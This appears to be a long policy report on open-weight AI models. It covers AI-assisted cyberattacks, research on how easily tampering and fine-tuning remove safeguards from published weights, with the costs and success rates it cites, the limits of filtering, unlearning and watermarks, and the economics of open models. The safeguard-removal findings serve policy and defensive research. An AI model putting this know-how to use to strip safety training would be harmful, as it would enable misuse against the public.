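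It is not publicly known whether open or proprietary models were used in these attacks and discoveries, or in some cases whether AI was used at all. GLM-5.3's weights came out about eight weeks before the worst of the wave, as one would expect if the model contributed. But better proprietary models, or defenders who had been searching since April, could have produced much the same wave. Japan's AI Safety Institute mentions a report of attackers running an open-weight model on cloud computers they had taken over, so criminals do use such models, but nothing in that report connects them with PHP2Shell or Binance.

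"Black October" also combines announcements of flaws with thefts and break-ins. Announcing a flaw often means that defenders have found it and that a fix exists or is on the way, so a record number of announcements in a month could mean that defenders were doing unusually well. Thefts and break-ins are direct evidence of harm, but Binance is a poor test because, as Lambert says, thieves were robbing cryptocurrency companies long before AI could help.

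A bigger problem with using the quiet of September to judge an open release of Mythos in April is that defenders had been using Mythos Preview for almost five months by the time GLM-5.3 came out. If Anthropic had published the weights on the first day, attackers would have had the model before defenders found any of the flaws they discovered in those months. The calm after GLM-5.3 may therefore show that the head start worked, but it could also mean that the danger was never very great, or that criminals take more than a month to adopt a new tool.

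Lambert admits he should have said what he meant by "fine". A useful forecast would specify a quantity, such as the number of hospitals that turn patients away after an attack, and a date for counting it.

### Who used the head start

Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview, began on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the model. OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak. Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 flaws, but a better measure of what the head start achieved would be how many of those flaws maintainers had fixed by the end of August, and how many users had installed the fixes.

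Organisations chosen by Anthropic benefited first, followed by anyone whose software they examined. This spreads protection sensibly if most of the world relies on the same browsers and operating systems. It does much less for a company with its own software, which no Glasswing partner has a reason to examine. Such a company had to wait for a model it could use freely, and by then attackers could use one too.

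Open models have also helped defenders. Z.ai says it found 2,436 flaws with GLM-5.3, including some around 40 years old that human reviewers had missed. It rated 1,097 of the flaws as medium or high severity. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate July's attack. According to The Next Web, the company's Clem Delangue claims that the systems that stopped the attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, and he is probably right, because Hugging Face has AI engineers and its own hardware, which most victims of attacks lack.

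Attackers have similar problems in putting a model to use. Besides building the attack, they have to choose targets, deliver it and avoid detection, and Lambert takes some comfort from this. Anthropic agrees that those steps take time and resources, but thinks scarce expertise held back building the attack most, and that this obstacle has largely gone. Saxe partly disagrees with both. He thinks no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, and that a private, unmonitored agent is dangerous mainly because it can help with all of them. If Anthropic is right, the effect should appear soon, mainly as more attacks on newly fixed flaws, as Chmura forecast. If Saxe is right, it may appear more slowly but across every kind of crime, including fraud that involves no software flaw.

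These views imply different defences. Quicker patching counters attacks on known flaws but not an agent that persuades an employee to hand over a password. For that, organisations need limits on what one stolen account can reach and people who notice when somebody misuses it. Even the Lawfare columnist who wants governments to concentrate on cybersecurity admits that it will be "a heavy lift".

Security teams can use the available time a little better by choosing more carefully which flaws to fix first. They already rank flaws by severity and by whether criminals are known to exploit them. Japan's AI Safety Institute suggests also asking whether a freely available model can build a working attack on the flaw. If GLM-5.3 can and GLM-5.2 could not, a company that runs the affected software has a reason to fix that flaw sooner. The institute has not tested whether this improves the order in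 which people patch. It also warns against treating a flaw as less urgent because a model fails to exploit it, since an attacker with better tools may get more out of the same weights, as the institute's own first attempt with GLM-5.3 showed.

Money also affects who gets protected. Nanos and colleagues expect AI companies to earn more than $50 billion from cyber defence in 2027, and write that these companies are "creating the disease, and selling the vaccine". Large companies can pay for this defence, but a volunteer who maintains a small open-source library usually cannot, although thousands of businesses may depend on it. A free model gives that volunteer some help, but so does a partner in a programme like Glasswing who finds the flaw and sends a finished fix with the report.

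## Whether safeguards can survive in published weights

Anyone who runs a downloaded model can switch off the classifiers and monitoring around it, so a safeguard meant to restrain them has to be in the weights and survive any further training they do. Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical problems in managing the risks of open-weight models, and ten of them concern this kind of tampering. Since enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, they aim only to make tampering laborious enough to deter attackers.

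### Why refusal training is easily undone

Refusal training comes after the long first stage that gives a model its knowledge. It uses far fewer examples and mainly changes how the model responds to dangerous requests, leaving the knowledge needed for a full answer in the weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' inner workings, describes the view that safety fine-tuning often adds only a behavioural "wrapper" around abilities that remain. An attacker therefore only has to undo the refusal training, which takes very little data, and doesn't have to teach the model any virology or hacking.

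In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights. They scored each tampered version from 0 to 1 by how fully and convincingly it complied with harmful requests, and counted only versions that kept at least 90% of the original model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. The most harmful version of every model scored above 0.74. In preliminary trials, models with 32 and 70 billion weights were about as easy to tamper with.

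The condition about general ability matters because careless tampering can badly damage a model's abilities. When the researchers dropped the condition, one model's general score fell from 59% to 18% while its harmfulness score rose. Such a model may comply with every request but still be of little use to a criminal.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals. Hossain and colleagues found that it made models more compliant with harmful requests, and Tse and colleagues warn that businesses may weaken a model's safeguards this way without intending to.

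### Filtering the training data

If dangerous material never enters the training data, an attacker has much less to uncover. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. As a stand-in for real weapons information, they used WMDP-Bio, a public set of questions on knowledge that is related to biological threats but fairly harmless in itself.

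Their filter had two stages. The first searched for words on a blocklist that a language model had compiled from 24,453 scientific documents. About 92% of the documents in the main training set contained too few of these words to raise concern and were kept. In the second stage, a small classifier checked the rest and removed those it rated as too closely related to biological threats. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, and the whole filtering process took about a day and a half on 80 GPUs. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed everything the blocklist caught, which was 8.4% of the main training documents, many of them harmless.

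The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general ability, but no better than chance on the strictest version of the biology test. O'Brien and colleagues wrote that version because a model could score 46% on the original just by always picking the longest of the four answers.

They then fine-tuned the models on biology text to see how quickly the missing knowledge came back. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text, which quickly disabled those safeguards, had no effect on the filtered models' biology scores.

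The attack's 10,000 steps took about 17 hours on two H200 GPUs, which would cost roughly $150 at 2026 rental prices. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge how little computing this takes, but argue that good text for the fine-tuning would be harder to get. Producing the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and a collection of truly dangerous material would require rarer expertise. Their argument seems plausible for a lone novice, but Casper and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, later wrote that it is unclear how much of an obstacle the data would be. If one group overcomes that obstacle and shares the result, others don't have to.

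Filtering training data seems to work better as models get larger, at least among small models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes a filter that removes individual words and fragments instead of whole documents. In a model with 1.8 billion weights, it made training about 7,000 times less efficient in the unwanted subject. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports a similar trend in models that work with proteins instead of text. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made those models worse at viral proteins but not at others, and the effect tended to be stronger in larger models, up to 3 billion weights.

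### Where filtering has fallen short

OpenAI also filtered the training data for gpt-oss, whose larger version is many times the size of the models in these studies. But Casper and colleagues report that the filtering was ineffective in OpenAI's own worst-case study.

Outsiders can't tell why, because model cards often omit how much data a developer removed and how much computing power it used for the filter. OpenAI's filter may have missed too much. Or a large model may be able to work out dangerous facts from harmless text, which Casper and colleagues list as an open question. A better filter could fix the first problem, but the second would get worse as models improved.

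Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) also dispute the tamper resistance of the *Deep Ignorance* models themselves. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, they attacked a filtered and an unfiltered model for 293 steps. On the material used in the attack, the unfiltered model reached 68.9% and the filtered one 58.5%. After a preparation that took little compute and left its initial answers unchanged, the filtered model reached 69.3%. Rosati and colleagues call the original resistance an artefact and suggest that filtering may add little or none.

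Their evidence is too limited to settle this. They ran each attack only three times and for far fewer steps than O'Brien and colleagues did. On questions that were not part of the attack, the prepared filtered model still scored lower than the unfiltered one (54.0% against 60.0%), although results varied enough between runs that the gap could be due to chance. Elsewhere in the paper, they present their result more cautiously, as limiting what developers can guarantee rather than as showing whether filtering is useful.

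The theoretical part of their argument is stronger. They prove that a model can contain no information about a subject and still learn it almost at once. In their simplest example, the right answer is always the same as the input *X*, which is either +1 or −1. The model computes *a* × *X* and is released with *a* = 0, so it always answers 0 and reveals nothing about *X*. Its error is ½(*a* − 1)², which has a slope of −1 at *a* = 0. One training step of size 1 therefore moves *a* to 1, which makes every answer correct. Real models are vastly more complicated, but the example shows that proving dangerous information is gone from a model does not, in general, guarantee that the model will be slow to relearn it.

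A filtered model can also use information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract. A method called circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its processing of harmful material, made this harder. But no combination of defences held up when the attacker could both fine-tune the model and supply information.

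How much this matters depends on what the attacker can find. Someone who already has the right paper may not need the model. But human experts are better than novices at finding answers online, and Casper and colleagues suspect the same is true of models. If so, a filtered model with a search tool would still be less dangerous than an unfiltered one. They know of no test of this in large models.

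Hacking skills are harder to filter out of training data than dangerous biology knowledge. A developer can leave out much of virology and still have a good general assistant, but most customers want a model that understands code, and a flaw must be found before it can be either fixed or exploited. Casper and colleagues treat filtering for skills this closely linked as an unsolved problem. GLM-5.3's hacking ability grew during later training, when Z.ai rewarded the model for finding flaws, so removing documents from the first stage of training would probably not have prevented it.

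Filtering also doesn't seem to work well for attitudes, such as a tendency to produce abuse. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because being abusive takes no precise knowledge, while a laboratory procedure depends on details that appear in only a few documents.

### Training that anticipates tampering

Other researchers try to make a model resist fine-tuning by simulating the attack while they train it. In outline, they look for the weights θ that minimise

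**L(θ) + λ · max H(a(θ))**

where L is the model's error on ordinary tasks, a(θ) is the model after an attack, and H measures how harmful that version is. The maximum is over all the attacks the developer simulates, and λ sets how much usefulness the developer will give up for safety. The developer is looking for a model that stays fairly harmless even after the most effective of those attacks.

Each simulated attack is a small training run inside the main one, so the method takes a lot of compute. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes a variant that uses less compute by searching for weights where small changes have little effect. This variant reportedly matches the resistance of TAR, one of the best-known methods, and runs much faster.

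Later tests suggest that matching TAR is a modest achievement. Hossain and colleagues found that the version published by TAR's inventors had a worst-case harmfulness score 0.12 lower than the same model without the defence. But its score on the general test had dropped from about 45% to 18% before any attack. Part of that drop came from wrongly formatted answers and the rest from wrong answers. When Hossain and colleagues applied TAR to three models themselves, it helped slightly with one and made no difference to the others.

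They also retested six other defences, and none withstood the full range of attacks while keeping the model useful. Two cut the Llama models' general scores to below 10% and still left most of the harmfulness. A defence called Booster did much better against a deliberately weak attack after careful tuning, reducing one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. At full strength, the same kind of attack raised every tuned model's score to at least 0.82. These defences might therefore help a business that weakens a model's safeguards by accident, but they would not stop someone from removing them deliberately.

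Inventors of a defence often report that it withstands training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but according to Casper and colleagues, the best result other researchers have confirmed is several hundred steps. They think this is partly because each method trains the model against only a narrow class of attacks, and attackers can use others.

### Removing knowledge after training

Unlearning is meant to remove an ability from a finished model. If it worked, a developer who found a dangerous skill during testing could remove that skill without repeating the most expensive part of training.

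*Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (Proud and Fram, 2026), a study for Reflection, the company that makes Beam, tested whether existing methods could remove an ability, keep it removed under attack, and preserve neighbouring skills. No method did all three in the tests, which used harmless stand-ins for dangerous abilities in models with up to 8 billion weights.

In one experiment, a model trained to refuse geography questions refused all 159 that it was asked. But when it was given a list of possible answers, it picked the right one 90.8% of the time, compared with 96.2% for the original model. Testing it only with direct questions would have made the training look completely successful.

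Proud and Fram also tried to remove the programming language Perl while keeping Python and Bash. Light edits to one layer of the model did this cleanly in all five runs, but each time the model regained at least half of its lost performance after fine-tuning on eight examples. Heavier edits across all 36 layers were hard to control. In one run, the share of Perl problems the model could solve fell from 45.5% to 11.4% within six training steps. They tried to stop such edits at the right moment, but in three of five runs the edits did unacceptable damage to Bash before removing enough Perl. The same thing happened in all five new runs after they added Bash to the skills the method was supposed to protect.

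Attacking a computer system has a lot in common with defending one, just as Perl has a lot in common with Bash. The experiment therefore supports the worry that developers can't yet remove offensive hacking skills from a model without harming useful ones, though it did not test hacking directly. Proud and Fram conclude that unlearning after training "cannot carry an open-weight safety case on its own today". Their employer would benefit from a method that worked, which makes the negative result more credible.

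In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) intervene earlier, during training. They filtered medical documents out of the training data. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they used some of the removed documents to take one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. In a model with about a billion weights, an attacker then needed 20 times as much fine-tuning to match an unfiltered model's grasp of medical text. The increase was only threefold in their smallest model and grew at each larger size. The model's general ability suffered little, although it did somewhat worse in biology, the subject closest to medicine.

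The idea is promising, but the attacker still needed only 2.09 million tokens, up from 0.10 million, and a determined person could collect that many. Glarou and Jaggi used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous subjects, and they say the trend may not continue with those subjects or in larger models.

### Watermarks and fingerprints

A developer that can't prevent tampering may still want to know where its model has gone. It can hide a signature, called a watermark, in the model's output or weights. Investigators can also look for a fingerprint, a naturally occurring pattern that points to the model's origin.

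Output watermarks help people recognise machine-made text and images. The provider of a proprietary model can add one to everything the model produces. With published weights, users can often skip the step that adds it, and Tse and colleagues warn that disinformation and fake images then become harder to trace. Developers can train the watermark into the weights instead, but Casper and colleagues cite evidence that changes such as compression, fine-tuning or merging two models can make it undetectable. People often make these changes for innocent reasons. Some marks that identify the model itself last longer, but they can also fail after a combination of changes, or when someone trains a new model on the original model's answers.

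Fingerprints are more promising because nobody has to add them in advance. Researchers can already reconstruct a family tree of models from the weights alone, and can test with little compute whether two models were trained independently. Checking models at scale is harder. Hugging Face hosts about two million models, so if a test wrongly matched one unrelated model in a thousand, checking them all against a single popular original would produce about 2,000 false matches. Existing methods are also less reliable when a model has several parents or when someone deliberately hides its origin.

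Tracing can help enforce a licence or find every copy that inherited a fault. It is much less useful against someone who keeps a modified model on a private machine, because investigators can't examine the weights unless they seize the computer.

A related technique, proof of training, would let a developer prove cryptographically that it had left certain data out of a model's training. Outsiders could then check a claim about filtering instead of trusting it. At present, the technique requires far too much computation for a large model.

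### How to measure durability

A safeguard's durability is the least effort an attacker needs to defeat it. Testers can try only some of the possible attacks, so they tend to overestimate durability. A new attack can lower the estimate but never raise it, which helps explain why so many early claims have been revised downward.

A useful result has to specify the attacker's resources in more than training steps. Researchers decide how much text goes into each step, so the same number of steps can involve very different amounts of work. Casper and colleagues mention tokens, computing power and human effort as other measures, and point out that even thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. For biology, the most informative measure may be the time and expertise needed to assemble the data.

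Testers should also use varied attacks, chosen by people other than the safeguard's inventors. Most studies focus on fine-tuning, but compressing a model or merging it with another can also weaken its safeguards. Proud and Fram add that testers should use the exact version people will download. Developers usually round the weights before publishing them, and in some experiments rounding erased most of the effect of a gentle edit or a gentle attack. A safeguard might therefore look stronger or weaker in tests than it is in use.

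Finally, the cost of training a similar model from scratch limits how much protection a safeguard in the weights can add, because anyone who can afford that training doesn't need to tamper with the published model. So far, safeguards have been shown to withstand only attacks that cost a very small fraction of that amount.

| Safeguard and study | Fine-tuning tokens | Share of original training tokens | Result |
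|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering, O'Brien and colleagues | 305 million | 0.055% | Resisted up to this point |
| Filtering, Glarou and Jaggi | 0.10 million | 0.0005% | Caught up with an unfiltered model |
| Filtering, then unlearning, Glarou and Jaggi | 0.15 million | 0.0007% | Caught up |
| Filtering with suppression during training, Glarou and Jaggi | 2.09 million | 0.010% | Caught up |

The two results for filtering alone differ by a factor of about 3,000 in tokens. The models differed in size and subject, and so did the tests. O'Brien and colleagues asked specialised questions about biology, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well the model predicted medical text, which may recover much sooner than the ability to answer hard questions. We therefore can't tell from these figures which filter was better. A developer that reports only that its model "resists 300 million tokens" gives readers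 very little information about how dangerous the model could become.

Few developers report work on making safeguards resist tampering. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for the ten most-downloaded families of language models released in 2025. Six mentioned curating the training data for safety, and only the documentation for gpt-oss reported tests of deliberate tampering. None mentioned training models to resist tampering or methods of tracing copies. Some companies may have done this work without publishing it.

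### The result that would change release decisions

For biology, the most valuable test would compare a filtered model close to the frontier with an otherwise identical unfiltered one. Independent testers would need search tools, real specialist data under secure conditions, and at least the million dollars that OpenAI assumed its attacker had. If the filtered model still gave people no more dangerous help than existing open models, and remained useful for ordinary medicine and biology, its developer would have a good reason to publish weights it would otherwise withhold.

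Training two frontier models for one experiment would be extremely expensive. A cheaper first step would be to train pairs of models at several sizes between 7 billion and 100 billion weights and measure how the cost of undoing the filter changes with size. In Glarou and Jaggi's small models, that cost rose steeply only when they added suppression to the filtering, so the trial should test the combination too. If the cost rises steeply, the full test is worth paying for. If it stays at a few hundred dollars, developers should ignore the filter when deciding whether to publish.

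No safeguard for hacking is close to ready for such a test. Until one is, a developer with a model like GLM-5.3 should assume that anyone who downloads it and has the hardware to run it can use all of its hacking ability.

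## What open release does for competition and innovation

A decision to publish a model's weights depends on the benefits as well as the added risk. Supporters expect lower prices, more companies building products, less dependence on suppliers, more privacy, better models for neglected languages and specialist fields, and research that outsiders could not otherwise do. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.ai, list all of these but give no figures. Economists have measured the effect on prices fairly well, but there is less evidence for the other benefits.

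### Rival hosts and lower prices

Anyone with a model's weights and enough computers can sell access to it, so companies that host the same open-weight model have to compete on price or speed. The developer of a proprietary model decides who may sell it. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) found 16 companies offering DeepSeek-V3, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5. Five services sold Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, all at the same price.

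*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) compares prices on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use hundreds of models. In the summer of 2025, closed models there cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens and open ones $0.23, about an eighth as much. These averages cover models of very different quality, but open models were still about 90% cheaper than closed ones with similar test scores. Two of the paper's four authors work for Microsoft and one for Amazon, which sell access to both kinds.

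Rivalry between hosts probably explains only part of the gap. Open models with more hosts tended to be cheaper, but the number of hosts accounts for only about 5% of the variation in log price (correlation −0.23). Hosts also don't have to earn back the cost of training, which the developer has already paid.

Developers of open models can charge high prices too. Marco Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, compares DeepSeek R1 with Moonshot's Kimi K3 in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026).

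| Model | Weights | Price per million tokens, input / output | Cost of running one standard set of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (2025) | Open | $0.55 / $2.19 | |
| OpenAI o1-preview | Closed | $15 / $60 | |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | Open | $3 / $15 | $2,437 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | $5 / $30 | $3,443 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | $10 / $50 | $5,631 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $1.40 / $4.40 | $712 |
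| Grok 4.5 | Closed | $2 / $6 | $640 |

DeepSeek charged less than 4% of OpenAI's price. Eighteen months later, Moonshot charged 50% to 60% as much per token as OpenAI for Kimi K3, but the model used so many tokens that running a set of tests cost only 29% less. The cheapest model to run on those tests, Grok 4.5, is proprietary. Moonshot set its price before it published the weights, so at first no rival host could undercut it.

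Price competition between hosts can also make misuse easier, because the cheapest host may be the one that spends least on checking what its customers do.

### The savings that users leave unclaimed

Despite their low prices, open models handled only about a fifth of the tokens on OpenRouter between May and September 2025 and brought in about 4% of the revenue. On GPQA, a test of PhD-level science questions, they scored about 90% as well as closed models. The average time an open model took to match the best closed model on that test fell from 27 weeks in the first half of 2024 to 13 weeks a year later.

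Nagle and Yue estimated how much money users could have saved by switching. For each week from June to August 2025, they took every closed model in use and looked for an open one that scored higher on a given test and cost less. If they found one, they calculated

**saving = tokens used × (price of the closed model − price of the open model)**

Alibaba's Qwen 235B scored 75% on GPQA and cost $0.18 per million tokens, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 67% and cost $2.00. A company that sent GPT-4.1 a billion tokens a month would have cut its bill from $2,000 to $180 by switching to Qwen.

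They repeated the calculation with four tests and three ways of choosing between suitable open models. Switching would have cut total spending by 57% to 80%, with a median of 70.6%. They then applied the median to an estimated $35.1 billion of worldwide spending on such services in 2025, which gives a saving of $24.8 billion a year. Other estimates of the market's size and the percentage saved give results from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion.

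The headline figure is the least certain part of the study. OpenRouter's 2025 sales were about $182 million, so Nagle and Yue scaled up their result almost 200 times. They argue that OpenRouter's customers are unusually willing to try open models, in which case other companies are missing out on even more savings. But the calculation treats a test score as a full measure of quality and does not subtract the cost of switching. Users could also have saved some of the money by moving to newer, cheaper closed models. Frank Nagle works for both MIT and the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software.

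Nagle and Yue also calculated that people who already used open models would have paid $350 million to $1.23 billion a year for the cheapest closed model of equal quality. This range is a better guide to the benefit in 2025 because it covers choices people actually made. It leaves out the value of fine-tuning and research, and any pressure open models put on closed models' prices.

Nagle and Yue suggest several reasons why most users kept paying for closed models, but could not measure how much each one matters. Companies have adjusted their prompts and software to a particular model. They want a supplier they can sue, they may not know about the alternatives, and a manager takes less personal risk by choosing a well-known supplier. Some people Nagle and Yue spoke to feared that foreign agents could intercept queries to a Chinese model even if it ran on a company's own computers.

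Taboga adds that most customers buy a service that includes the model, the software around it, up-to-date search, reliable computers and a contract. In Interconnects' *What comes next with open models*, Nathan Lambert writes that public tests seem to miss many of the closed models' most impressive improvements. If so, some of the switches that Nagle and Yue count as improvements would have left users with a worse model.

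### Use of open models in 2026

Many of OpenRouter's customers have switched since then. Taboga's estimates cover the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

| Week beginning | All tokens on OpenRouter | Those four companies' closed models | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 trillion | 0.34 trillion | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 trillion | 4.61 trillion | 62% |
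| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 trillion | 13.19 trillion | 23% |

The four companies' share fell sharply within six months, even though use of their closed models almost tripled. In the blog post *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, the investor Tunguz puts open-weight models at 69.1% of tokens in a more recent count. Their share of spending is probably much smaller. At Nagle and Yue's average prices, closed models would account for about 78% of spending with the other 30.9% of tokens.

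OpenRouter is also a poor guide to ordinary businesses. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* reports that in June 2026 only 5.8% of American businesses that paid for AI used platforms of this kind, up from 4.5% in January. The data come from Ramp's customers, and Ramp describes adoption of Chinese models as still very low. These findings are consistent if a few companies that use AI heavily account for most of the switching. One of them, the start-up Lindy, reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars.

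### Companies that build on someone else's model

A start-up that cannot afford to train a frontier model can fine-tune an open one and sell the result. Demirer and colleagues counted 43 organisations with models on the market in January 2025 and 85 in December, and most of the newcomers specialised in open models. The number of hosting companies rose from 27 to 90. The OECD counted 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024, but still calls the market "highly oligopolistic" because it costs so much to enter.

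Access to a good model does not guarantee a start-up's success. In *Can startups generate a competitive advantage with open AI tools?*, Impink and Wright compared similar software start-ups and found that those using generative AI in open product development raised about 15% less funding. The gap was widest in crowded markets where many rivals also used it this way. Start-ups that aimed at broad markets and adopted a tool within six months of its release raised about 30% more. Matching similar companies makes the comparison fairer, but other differences between them may still affect the results.

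These results make sense if a tool that every rival can download gives nobody a lasting advantage. Customers can still gain even if investors are disappointed, because competition forces start-ups to pass on some of the savings.

### Keeping, hiding and adapting a copy

In June 2026, a government order forced Anthropic to take two new models offline. Engine, a group that lobbies for start-ups, argues in *Predicable, consistent policy and open source key to startup competitiveness* that small companies need to know their AI tools will remain available. A company with its own copy of an open model has that assurance, but the copy soon becomes outdated, and the company still depends on a developer for the next model. Demirer and colleagues found that none of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in late 2025 had existed ten months earlier.

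Running a model privately is valuable when data are sensitive, as when Hugging Face analysed its attack logs with GLM-5.2. Tse and colleagues add that a local model works where the internet is unreliable. Armed forces also value offline use. *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (IANS, 2026) reports that one Chinese military project asked for models from four Chinese developers to run on a network with no internet connection.

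There is some good evidence that adaptation helps in specialist fields. In 2023 Meta's first two Llama models trailed GPT-4 by a wide margin on tests of mathematics and programming. Others then fine-tuned them into MathCoder and WizardCoder, which came close to GPT-4 or slightly beat it on those tests, according to *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025). The case that adaptation helps with small languages is weaker. Tse and colleagues reasonably point out that proprietary developers may neglect these languages, but the best closed model could still outperform an adapted open one in a given language. Finding out would require testing both with native speakers.

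Fine-tuning can remove safeguards as easily as it adds skills. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) cites an estimate that $4,400 was enough to cut the newest Z.ai model's refusal rate on harmful requests from about 95% to between 3% and 6%.

### Research before and after the first Llama

Mahyar Habibi, an economist at Bocconi University, made one of the few attempts to measure how an open release affects research. Meta released the first Llama on 24 February 2023. Habibi counted weekly contributions, mainly changes to code, on the programming site GitHub, and compared about 6,400 people who had worked on language-model research with about 4,800 contributors to popular projects outside AI. The study measures each person's activity relative to their own earlier average. In outline,

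**effect = change among language-model researchers − change among the others**

For example, if the researchers' activity had risen by 90% and everyone else's by 10%, the estimated effect would be 80 percentage points. Habibi's estimates range from 40% to 140%, depending on method and period. Activity fell in the first week, perhaps because people were trying out the new model, then rose for several weeks.

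The timing makes it hard to be sure that Llama caused the increase. ChatGPT was three months old, and programmers outside AI had less reason to respond to the excitement about it. The researchers' activity was also rising somewhat before Llama came out. GPT-4 followed on 14 March, but Habibi still found a clear, though smaller, increase when counting only activity before that date. Habibi excluded Meta's employees but could not tell which of the other researchers used Llama, and acknowledges that these limits rule out strong causal claims. Contributions to public projects rose among academics but not noticeably among researchers in industry.

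Meta also released this first version only to researchers and institutions, under a licence that banned commercial use. The study is therefore decent evidence for giving a model's weights to many researchers, which a developer can do without releasing them publicly.

Some safety research needs the weights as well. Hossain and colleagues' tampering tests, for example, required modifying copies of the models. Researchers who study how a model works inside have to read its internal states, which most APIs do not allow. Outsiders can also use the weights to check a developer's claims about a model's abilities and safety, but only for the models that developers publish.

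Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, mentions work from May 2026 in which researchers removed open models' safeguards quickly and easily. Developers can use such a study to find weaknesses in their defences, but attackers can also copy its method.

### Chinese models in American companies

On 20 November 2026 two Republican committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a joint report of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China. They had spent seven months investigating why American companies use Chinese open-weight models. They concluded that such use is already widespread but hard to track, partly because companies can download a model without paying the developer or signing a contract, as Airbnb and DoorDash had done.

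| Company | What the chairmen reported |
|---|---|
| Airbnb | Runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the US. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. |
| Anysphere | Built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor programming tool, on a Moonshot model. This became public only after an independent developer noticed. |
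| DoorDash | Put 25 Chinese model families to work, each costing at least $5,000 to run. Replacing one of them could take six months, but DoorDash could drop most of the others almost immediately. |

Companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best closed ones. Over the previous year, Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on the leading download site. In the latest ranking the committees reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.

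The chairmen fear a repeat of what happened with Huawei and ZTE, whose cheap telecoms equipment spread through small American networks until Congress set up a $5 billion programme to replace it. They write that Chinese developers sell at a loss with state support and have begun to tighten their licences now that customers depend on their models. They also cite independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request involved politically sensitive subjects.

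The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. DoorDash's answer suggests that a company can replace most models far more easily than a network of radio masts, and a new licence doesn't change the terms for a copy that someone already has. The committees also accept that running a model on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China. The finding about insecure code is more worrying, because a flaw trained into a model is present wherever the model runs, even with no connection to China. This matters most for a product like Cursor, whose customers put the code it writes into their own software. Buyers can test for such flaws only if they know which model they are using.

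The chairmen also point to South Korea, where an attacker broke into several banks in late September and early October, reportedly with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The attack is evidence about the danger of publishing capable weights, but it has little to do with Airbnb's customer service, because an attacker can download DeepSeek's models whether or not any American company uses them.

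*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chairmen want the country to build competitive American open models and to bar Chinese ones from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Smalley that companies will "as always" put low cost ahead of security. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times covered an earlier stage of the inquiry in *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), where Chinese experts called the inquiry political and warned that it would raise American companies' costs. The newspaper has an obvious interest in saying so, but the price gap Nagle and Yue measured makes the point about costs plausible.

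### How far openness spreads power

Publishing weights spreads some kinds of power but not others. It allows ninety companies to compete to host models and thousands to build products on them.

Training is much more concentrated. Nagle and Yue found that all the heavily used models in their data, open and closed, came from companies rather than universities, charities or volunteers. The most powerful open models of 2025 came mainly from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. A business that leaves OpenAI for one of these models has more choice of host, but a few firms still decide what the next good open model will be like, and the Chinese government can influence them.

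Taboga expects open models to move profits around the industry without eliminating them. Companies that own something scarce, such as computing power or a large customer base, can gain when models become cheap. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in early 2025 to $82 billion a year later, even though DeepSeek's cheap R1 model had led some investors to expect less demand for chips. Many other things drove that growth. Demirer and colleagues estimate that a 10% price cut raises use by only a little over 10% in the short run, so lower prices alone would barely have increased spending.

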